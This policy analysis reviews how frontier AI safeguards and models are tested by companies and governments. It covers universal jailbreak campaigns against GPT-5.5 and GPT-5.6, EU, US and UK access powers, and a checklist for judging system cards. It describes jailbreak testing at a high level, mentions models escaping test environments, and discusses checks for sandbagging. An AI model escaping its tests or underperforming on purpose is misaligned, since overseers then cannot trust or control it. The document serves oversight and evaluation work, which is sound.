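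Providers use their own staff, private red-teaming firms, government teams, public bounties and automated attackers to test safeguards. Public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses. Firms that test every launch waste less time because they already know the safeguards, but they may keep trying the same ideas, so a provider should include some newcomers.

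### Deciding what counts as a break

Testers look mainly for a "universal jailbreak", one method that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, because a single bad answer is usually a minor failure. A serious cyberattack can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and with a universal jailbreak the attacker doesn't need a new trick at every step. If the attacker did need one and each trick worked 90% of the time, the chance of getting through 50 steps without a failure would be about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰).

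A jailbreak also has to leave the model useful. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and ran it on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes.

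Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find the jailbreak. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

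Anthropic also blocks many fairly harmless requests as a safety margin, so a tester who gets one of them answered has not necessarily broken an important safeguard. Providers and testers should agree before the attack begins on which answers would count as a successful attack, or they may argue about it afterwards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one such dispute, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

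### Measuring how hard the safeguards are to break

Davies said in December 2025 that UK AISI had broken every system it tested. A pass-or-fail result would therefore not have distinguished between them. The time an expert needs to break a system is more informative. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies gave a similar comparison, in which the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in safeguards.

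The number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak depends on the expert's skill and on what they can see. A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning will usually find a weakness faster than a criminal who sees only a refusal. Testers should also record how many alerts they set off, because a provider might ban a real attacker before they finish the jailbreak. But an attacker can take months and open new accounts, so six expert hours is a low barrier even if an ordinary criminal would need 20 times as long.

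Counting attempts gives a more precise number, but that number can mislead. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

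Human attempts are not independent either. Suppose the 300 attempts are variations on 10 ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't. The testers then have closer to 10 results than 300, and as many as 26% of comparable ideas could still work. People also learn from failure, so an expert's chance of success may be much higher on the third day than on the first.

OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra more strictly. The attackers could adapt to the model's answers, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. This reflects the threat from criminals more closely than an average does, since a criminal needs only one success. But OpenAI tested the model without the production filters, so the test could not show how well the whole product would resist attacks.

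### The GPT-5.5 test

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In AISI's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI made the model generally available and relied on safeguards to limit the most dangerous cyber work to vetted users. It supported the release with an internal finding that these safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, so Appendix 3.3 would have required thorough testing of the safeguards.

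On difficult cyber prompts drawn from real use, GPT-5.5 itself followed OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4. This also left slightly more for the filters and account controls to handle.

AISI attacked the safeguards before release and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

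OpenAI replied that other outside experts had also attacked the cyber safeguards. Their campaigns showed that later configurations better resisted previously seen jailbreaks, and the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak "from these campaigns". This is evidence that OpenAI's fixes helped. But OpenAI does not say that the campaigns included AISI's jailbreak, and blocking known attacks does not show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

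Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly too strong, since there were other outside testers, although the public had only OpenAI's account of their findings. Transformer acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and account bans added protection. The configuration problem was probably an ordinary mistake, but it mattered a great deal because AISI did not get a working version to test before the launch.

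### What testers can do with several versions

Government testers had better conditions in 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began testing biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work with both governments' testers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with daily contact at critical times.

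For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI again gave AISI several rounds of testing.

| Safeguards tested | What government testers received | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology | Prototypes, internal policy, the monitor's chain of thought, and the option to have individual safeguards disabled | More than a dozen vulnerability reports; later attacks took sophisticated methods and set off many alerts |
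| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Several classifier versions, configurations from unprotected to fully protected, design details, live classifier scores | Several universal jailbreaks; one led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching them |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | The monitor's chain of thought, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

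By testing the whole product in 2025, AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Tests of a single filter would miss such errors. In AISI's view, OpenAI's full moderation system became substantially stronger over the summer.

The GPT-5.6 results are less reassuring, but they are the most useful for interpreting OpenAI's reply about GPT-5.5. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, about five weeks before launch, and OpenAI fixed everything they found. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated attacks. Yet in every round AISI found universal jailbreaks, which appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A provider can therefore fix every known jailbreak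 and still have safeguards that an expert team could defeat in hours.

The safeguards on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were broken within hours, but this does not show that GPT-5.6's were no better. AISI was helped by seeing the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels, which a real attacker would not see. A fairer comparison would give the same testers the same access to both systems.

Charnock and colleagues warn that if testers get detailed access, leaked information about classifier weaknesses could help attackers. But excluding testers also has drawbacks. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI, which was to get Mythos 5.1 only later, lost the chance to test it while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

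### Leaving days for the retest

When US testers at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but properly checking a fix to a safeguard takes longer.

Testers should first repeat the original attack on the new version, then try variations, and then spend time on new ideas. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier tests and launched new automated attacks. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attackers that it had not used in training, which helps show whether the model has learned to resist only familiar attacks. Testers should also send harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything will pass any attack test, but the provider will soon have to loosen it.

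Within the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example, a schedule might look like this, with ability tests running alongside:

| Business days | Safeguard work |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Check that the test account behaves like the planned product |
| 2–7 | First round of attacks |
| 8–10 | Provider makes fixes |
| 11–13 | Second round |
| 14–15 | Provider makes final fixes and freezes the configuration |
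| 16–18 | Testers attack the frozen configuration |
| 19–20 | Testers report and the provider decides |

Two experts working eight hours a day would have 48 hours for the last round, eight times as long as AISI needed to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. They should repeat the first day's check on day 16, so that a configuration error wastes an hour rather than the whole retest. The provider should record exactly which model, filters and settings the experts attacked, and release only that combination.

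If the last round of testing finds a serious break in a safeguard, the provider needs to delay the launch, restrict the model to vetted users, or decide whether to release it as if that safeguard did not exist. The same applies if the testers run out of time. A provider that sets the launch date first and uses all the remaining time for fixes will release safeguards that nobody outside the company has tested.

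## What governments can ask for when they test models themselves

The government teams that attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 could do so because the companies agreed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a provider to open a model for testing and to fine one that refuses. The United States and the United Kingdom still rely on voluntary access, although the US government put heavy pressure on companies in the summer of 2026.

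### How the Commission orders access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes. It can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without first requesting information, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before either type of evaluation.

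Before requesting access, the Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and other precautions. A provider that gives full answers at this stage might avoid a compliance evaluation, because the Office would already have the information it needs.

If the European Commission goes ahead, it adopts a formal decision. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the decision must specify the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to supply, the conditions, and the deadline. The Commission may also set minimum speeds and volumes for the model's responses. A slow connection can prolong an evaluation as much as a usage cap does.

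The access may include:

- an API or internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running
- every level of access that the provider's employees have

Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would struggle to justify asking for a model's weights to run a multiple-choice test. Within that limit, the Commission decides what access it needs, whereas under the Code the signatory makes the first judgement about what access is adequate. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

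Neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions helpful-only versions. But employee-level access would include any helpful-only version that the provider's staff use, and if the Commission had the weights, it could itself fine-tune the model to remove refusals.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. This protects test questions better than a contract, because the provider never records them. But switching off logging also removes a source of warnings if a model starts to break out of its test environment, as several did in 2026, so the Commission would have to monitor such tests itself.

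The decision sets a deadline for providing access, but the European Commission set no minimum or maximum period for the testing that follows, so its evaluators could in principle keep access for months if the evaluation needed it. A provider that cannot meet the deadline may ask for an extension before it expires, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

### Who tests for the Commission

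The AI Office can test models itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. Under its regulation, the Commission can select these experts through an open call, from a standing list created through such a call, directly from the scientific panel, or through an ordinary EU procurement procedure.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It also considers contracts the expert has had over at least the previous 12 months with any provider, including competitors of the company under evaluation. METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with frontier companies, so these contracts could count against some of the most experienced evaluators. The Commission must consider these ties but can still appoint an expert who has them.

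A provider can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify. This high standard stops a provider from delaying an evaluation by challenging each expert in turn.

### Fines and interim measures

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing access, but this seems to be a mistake, because Article 101 of the Act appears to set a single ceiling for all the conduct it covers, including refused access.

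The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It can ask to see the Commission's file only at this point, and it cannot see the Commission's internal documents.

The Commission has five years after a provider breaks the rules to impose a fine, but a request for access restarts the five-year period. If a provider broke the rules in September 2026 and the Commission requested access in September 2029, the deadline would move from 2031 to 2034. Further steps could extend it to 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

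In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider must appear at first sight to have infringed the Act. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

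It is less clear whether the Commission can demand a model still in development. Stan's article describes a power to evaluate models before release. But according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so experts doubt that it covers the July 2026 incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market suggests that it expects to intervene before some releases, but no court has settled how early it can do so.

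### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have ordered access to any model under Article 92 by early December 2026, but the AI Office had taken the preceding step of formally requesting information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and dealt with the Office directly.

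The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that as of October the Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a penalty. If the answers are insufficient, the first ground in Article 92 would be met.

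The Office may also need time to prepare. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. But Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

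The Office is still working out what counts as good access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The questions include which internal models and records evaluators should see, and whether their access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU negotiated with Anthropic for access to Mythos, one of the AI models most capable of hacking. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months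 later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI was quicker. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA was testing it a week later (Bénin Web TV, *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The Commission could not have used Article 92 for most of this period, because its powers only began in August. It would also have needed one of the two legal grounds. A cybersecurity agency may want a model as much to find flaws in European systems as to assess the model's risks.

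The White House caused part of the delay by restricting foreign access to Mythos while ENISA was negotiating, and foreign institutions' access remained uncertain after it eased the restrictions. If this happened again, an American provider could face a European order to give access to a model and an American order to withhold it. The regulation has no rule for resolving such a conflict.

### CAISI's agreements and the 30-day window

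In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has voluntary agreements with five large developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

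CAISI's new agreements cover tests both before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models the public had never used.

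On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second voluntary route, for models with advanced hacking abilities. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified set of tests within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

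The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which could happen weeks before the public launch. The order guarantees the government no minimum time and rules out using this section to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. It covers only hacking, while CAISI's agreements also cover other national security risks.

An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR called the final order's shorter period a "minor win" for the industry, which still feared that the voluntary system would later become mandatory. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* warned that this could happen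 indirectly, if the provisions were adopted in procurement standards and government contracts.

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. Outsiders therefore can't tell what access the agencies ask for beyond the outline in the order.

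### From the framework to the accord

US policy then shifted towards private auditors. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, names no agency to supervise it and does not specify what the auditors must test.

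In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors assess whether a company's controls work, which does not necessarily involve testing a model. The accord could therefore produce useful checks on companies' procedures without giving government testers any more time.

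### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework, so OpenAI and the government had to improvise. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

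OpenAI began a preview on 26 June for about 20 partners, each approved by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. This was almost the reverse of the order's plan, under which the government would test the model before any partners received it.

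Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). This suggests the extra testing improved the release, though Altman had an obvious reason to be polite. He had earlier supported extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*).

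Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI needed permission for the release. A source told Axios that the administration had approved it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official's account is consistent with the executive order, but Techopedia reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval.

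OpenAI also knew that in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which in effect took both models off the market. Techopedia reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic retrained a classifier and CAISI confirmed that it blocked the technique in question in more than 99% of attempts. Anthropic had disputed how serious the problem was. A company in this position can legally refuse a test, but refusing may be very expensive.

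### The UK institute's access

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies' cooperation. Its access has ranged from months of joint work on OpenAI's safeguards to a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A good working relationship does not guarantee access to the next model. According to Bloomberg, the institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, yet it had to wait for access to Mythos 5.1. A company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it at any time, and the company's government can also block it. The institute's technical reputation makes companies more likely to invite it to test their models, but it cannot require them to do so.

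### Should government testing be mandatory?

The best argument for a mandatory system is that companies should not decide whether anyone checks their models. Under voluntary arrangements, a company could refuse access to the model that most needs testing, or provide it too late for the results to matter. Government testers also have some advantages over private evaluators, because they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks and don't depend on fees from companies.

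Mandatory testing could also protect companies. The Commission has to state its reasons and specify the access it wants, and it has to hear the provider before imposing a fine. OpenAI had no comparable procedure when the White House asked it to restrict GPT-5.6. Under a nominally voluntary system backed by threats, companies have less certainty than under a clear law, and the public learns less about what the government demanded.

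The main objection to requiring governments to test every frontier model before release is that a shortage of testers would cause delays. Companies that use the models to find and fix security flaws would also have to wait. OpenAI raised a similar concern about the restricted preview, which kept GPT-5.6 from cybersecurity professionals and international partners. Mandatory access to weights would also create another place from which someone could steal them.

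The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers commitments like those in the accord to rules set in advance. Its paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that such rules are often too prescriptive, whereas companies that choose their own auditors can adapt as the technology changes. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises. This gives the accord some force, but only over what companies have promised. Cato also acknowledges that the accord doesn't specify when the government may intervene.

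These objections are strongest against a rule requiring government approval before any model is released. Article 92 instead lets the Commission choose which models to test and does not affect other releases. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the Commission has enough skilled staff to use the power and is willing to use it when a company resists.

### Comparing the time limits and the access

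The Code's example of "at least 20 business days" for evaluators is a minimum, while the US order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum. A government that gets only three days is therefore still within the order's limit.

Even the full 30 days contain only 20 to 22 weekdays, barely more than the Code's example. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have contained 10 weekdays, and the 90 days in the earlier draft would have contained about 64. If a signatory relied on a government body as its outside evaluator under Appendix 3.5, the Code's requirement for enough time would still apply. A short US test would not satisfy that requirement merely because it followed the executive order.

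| Route | Binding or voluntary | Who tests | Which version | How long | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 92 | Binding, with fines | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Whatever the decision names, possibly with weights and employee-level access | No minimum or maximum | The Commission; the provider can see parts of the file once it receives preliminary findings |
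| EU, ENISA | Negotiated | ENISA | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, after their first release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| US, CAISI agreements | Voluntary | CAISI | Unreleased and released models, often with reduced or no safeguards | No published minimum | CAISI, which discusses findings with the developer |
| US, executive order | Voluntary | Federal agencies | "Covered frontier models", before trusted partners get them | Up to 30 days | The government, which shares assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
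| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | The institute | Varies by agreement, sometimes with safeguards removed | From less than a week to several months in known cases | The institute and the developer; the institute publishes some findings |

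## Checking whether an evaluation met the requirements

The report a company publishes with a new frontier model normally lists many test scores, but the scores don't show whether the testers had the right version of the model, enough time or good tools. Signatories of the Code must document most of this and give the full account to the AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary.

### What a signatory must record

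The Code spreads the evidence over three sets of documents.

| Document | Contents on evaluations | Who sees it | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Report | Results, methods, elicitation, testers' access and resources, outside evaluators' reports | AI Office | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith |
| Additional records | Detailed descriptions of evaluations and safeguards; key decisions; reasons for choosing a method | AI Office, on request | The signatory keeps the descriptions for at least 10 years after release |
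| Public summary | High-level results and safeguards | Everyone | No deadline; due only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Samwald and colleagues require the signatory to describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation for each relevant evaluation in the Model Report. The signatory must compare the scores with human performance, where applicable, and across model versions and settings. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, so that the Office can see how much the release depends on the safeguards.

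The signatory must add at least five random samples (such as a question with the model's answer, or the record of a long run) from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will miss many faults. If a broken tool ruined 20% of the runs, all five samples would come from unaffected runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The Office would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of runs. It can ask for more than five, and should for any evaluation that the release decision depends on.

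The signatory must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, explain why it chose those evaluators, and describe whether and how their input affected the release decision. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. If no outside evaluators took part, the signatory must show which of the two exceptions in Appendix 3.5 applied.

A signatory that delays its Model Report must immediately send an interim version, which needs to cover only its reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. For the first three weeks after a launch, the Office could therefore have those reasons without the full test results that support them.

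The Code's 10-year rule clearly covers the descriptions of evaluations. It is less clear whether the rule covers the record of key decisions, which a signatory can compile when the Office asks for it. A careful company would record these decisions as it makes them, because staff leave and people may not remember a rushed launch accurately.

### What outsiders cannot see

The Model Report goes to the AI Office without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the Office has to protect confidential information in it. The public therefore can't normally see the random samples, the resources that in-house testers received, or the argument for treating a model as similarly safe.

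The public usually gets a system card, a document in which a company describes a model's testing and safeguards. A system card is not the Model Report. A company may use its card as the public summary, but that summary needs only "high-level descriptions" and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

If a card gives no testing dates, the company may have reported them only to the AI Office, or it may not have recorded them. A reader should mark such an item "not disclosed", and use "not done" only when the company or the evaluator says the work wasn't done, or when other published facts rule it out. Even then, it matters who didn't do the work, since one evaluator may have left a subject to another.

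### A checklist for a published report

A reader should go through this list once for each systemic risk, because a thorough biology evaluation can't make up for a missing one on hacking.

| Requirement | Evidence that it was met | Sign that it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version tested | The exact checkpoint, how it differs from the released one, and which safeguards were on | An unnamed version, or an early checkpoint with no later comparison |
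| Depth of access | A list of what evaluators could see or change, and why that was enough | "Early access" with no details, or a refused request with no reason |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant facts about training data, test sets and past results | Only results that the provider selected, or an assurance that findings agreed |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, token budgets, number of attempts, and the treatment of refusals and broken tasks | A single attempt per task, or scores still rising at the largest budget |
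| Days | The dates when evaluators got a working model, received the final version and reported | No dates, or fewer than 20 business days with no explanation |
| Computing and staff | Budgets, usage caps, team size and skills, and engineering help | Tests that the team dropped or cut short for lack of resources |
| Outside evaluator | A name, the risks covered, funding, editing rights and a separate report | Unnamed "experts", or a quotation with no report behind it |
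| Safeguard tests | Attacks on the configuration that shipped, the expert hours spent, and a retest after the last fix | Only a pass rate on fixed prompts, or attacks on an older configuration |

Suppose a company writes that external experts tested its model for three weeks and found no critical risk. Three weeks is 15 business days, so the company should explain why that was enough. "Critical" may be a tier that the company defined itself. The company also doesn't identify the experts, the model version or the risks they tested for, so a reader would have to mark most of the rows "not disclosed".

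A model's name isn't enough to identify a test setup. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has an effort setting that defaults to high but can be set to medium or low, as the blogger Zvi explains in *Claude Opus 4.5*. A test at low effort could miss abilities that customers get by default.

A concrete check on elicitation is more useful than a statement that the testers tried hard. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of one such check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one.

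Such a check can show less about the final model than about the mixture of snapshots as a whole. If the grader had found no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate across the mixture could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If only a quarter of the transcripts came from the final snapshot, the upper limit for that snapshot would be about 1.2%. Both figures assume that the grader detects sandbagging whenever it occurs, which the experiments by Taylor and colleagues give reason to doubt.

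### Two system cards from 2026

OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, and Anthropic published its Claude Opus 5.5 card on 22 September. METR tested both models. It published its own summary for GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the public launch (METR, 2026) and approved a summary in the Opus 5.5 card (METR, 2026). *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also names Frontier Design as an outside evaluator.

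The table applies the checklist to what the companies and METR have stated publicly.

| Requirement | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version tested | METR: Sol's final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Anthropic: a helpful-only variant for its test of covert influence campaigns |
| Depth of access | METR: API, with the raw chain of thought | METR: API |
| Information | METR: a setup guide, questionnaire answers, reports of internal incidents and benchmark scores | Anthropic cites internal measures of research speed; METR assessed the same question |
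| Elicitation | OpenAI: scores at several levels of reasoning effort | METR: five tasks, with an emphasis on long and difficult work |
| Days | METR: not disclosed | METR: 10 business days |
| Computing and staff | OpenAI: over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks; METR's team size not disclosed | METR worked under an unpaid agreement |
| Outside evaluator | METR, SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, among others | At least METR and Frontier Design |
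| Safeguard tests | Repeated attacks by government, private and automated testers | Anthropic: cyber safeguards "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1; no evidence of a critical jailbreak |

#### GPT-5.6

The evidence on the version tested is good for Sol, because METR had both the final checkpoint and one without the usual refusals. But OpenAI released Sol with two smaller models, Terra and Luna, and treated all three as "High" capability for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. Sol's capability scores are probably a reasonable upper limit for the smaller models, but its safeguard results don't apply to Luna in the same way, because Luna has fewer safeguards.

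The four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, about 24 US business days before the launch. If they kept that access throughout, they had more time than the Code's example. METR couldn't measure the model's time horizon robustly, and readers can't tell from METR's summary whether more time would have helped, because it omits the testing dates and the size of the team.

The card contains more than one kind of jailbreak test, and they are easy to confuse. In one, OpenAI attacked the model without the full set of production safeguards and reported how often it resisted the attacks in the worst case. These results describe only one layer of protection, and OpenAI calls them "directional rather than definitive".

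The UK AI Security Institute's work provides the better evidence on the finished product. It found universal jailbreaks in every round. That result is worrying, but OpenAI still does fairly well on this row of the checklist because the checklist measures the quality of the testing.

OpenAI also gives some evidence of external validity. It replayed past conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the rate of prohibited content with the rate in real use. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. This is encouraging for everyday problems such as harassment, but a method that predicts fairly common failures may not predict rare attempts to build a weapon. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card because it had since changed the method too much.

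It also helps to check the dates within a card. On 3 August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. The addition is useful, but it doesn't show that these results informed a release decision made by 9 July. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. Someone comparing scores from two cards may be comparing different tests as well as different models.

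#### Claude Opus 5.5

METR had 10 business days, half the 20 that the Code gives as an example. If Anthropic relied on this evaluation under Appendix 3.5, it would need a reason for the shorter period, such as METR's earlier work on Claude models. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

The scope was also narrow. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Both questions are relevant to loss of control, because the Code includes self-improvement under that risk. But METR did not assess the model's alignment, so it covered only part of that risk, and it did not cover biology, hacking or manipulation.

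Anthropic writes that external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion that the model remains far from replacing its researchers, but METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of only the first might think METR had certified the result. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

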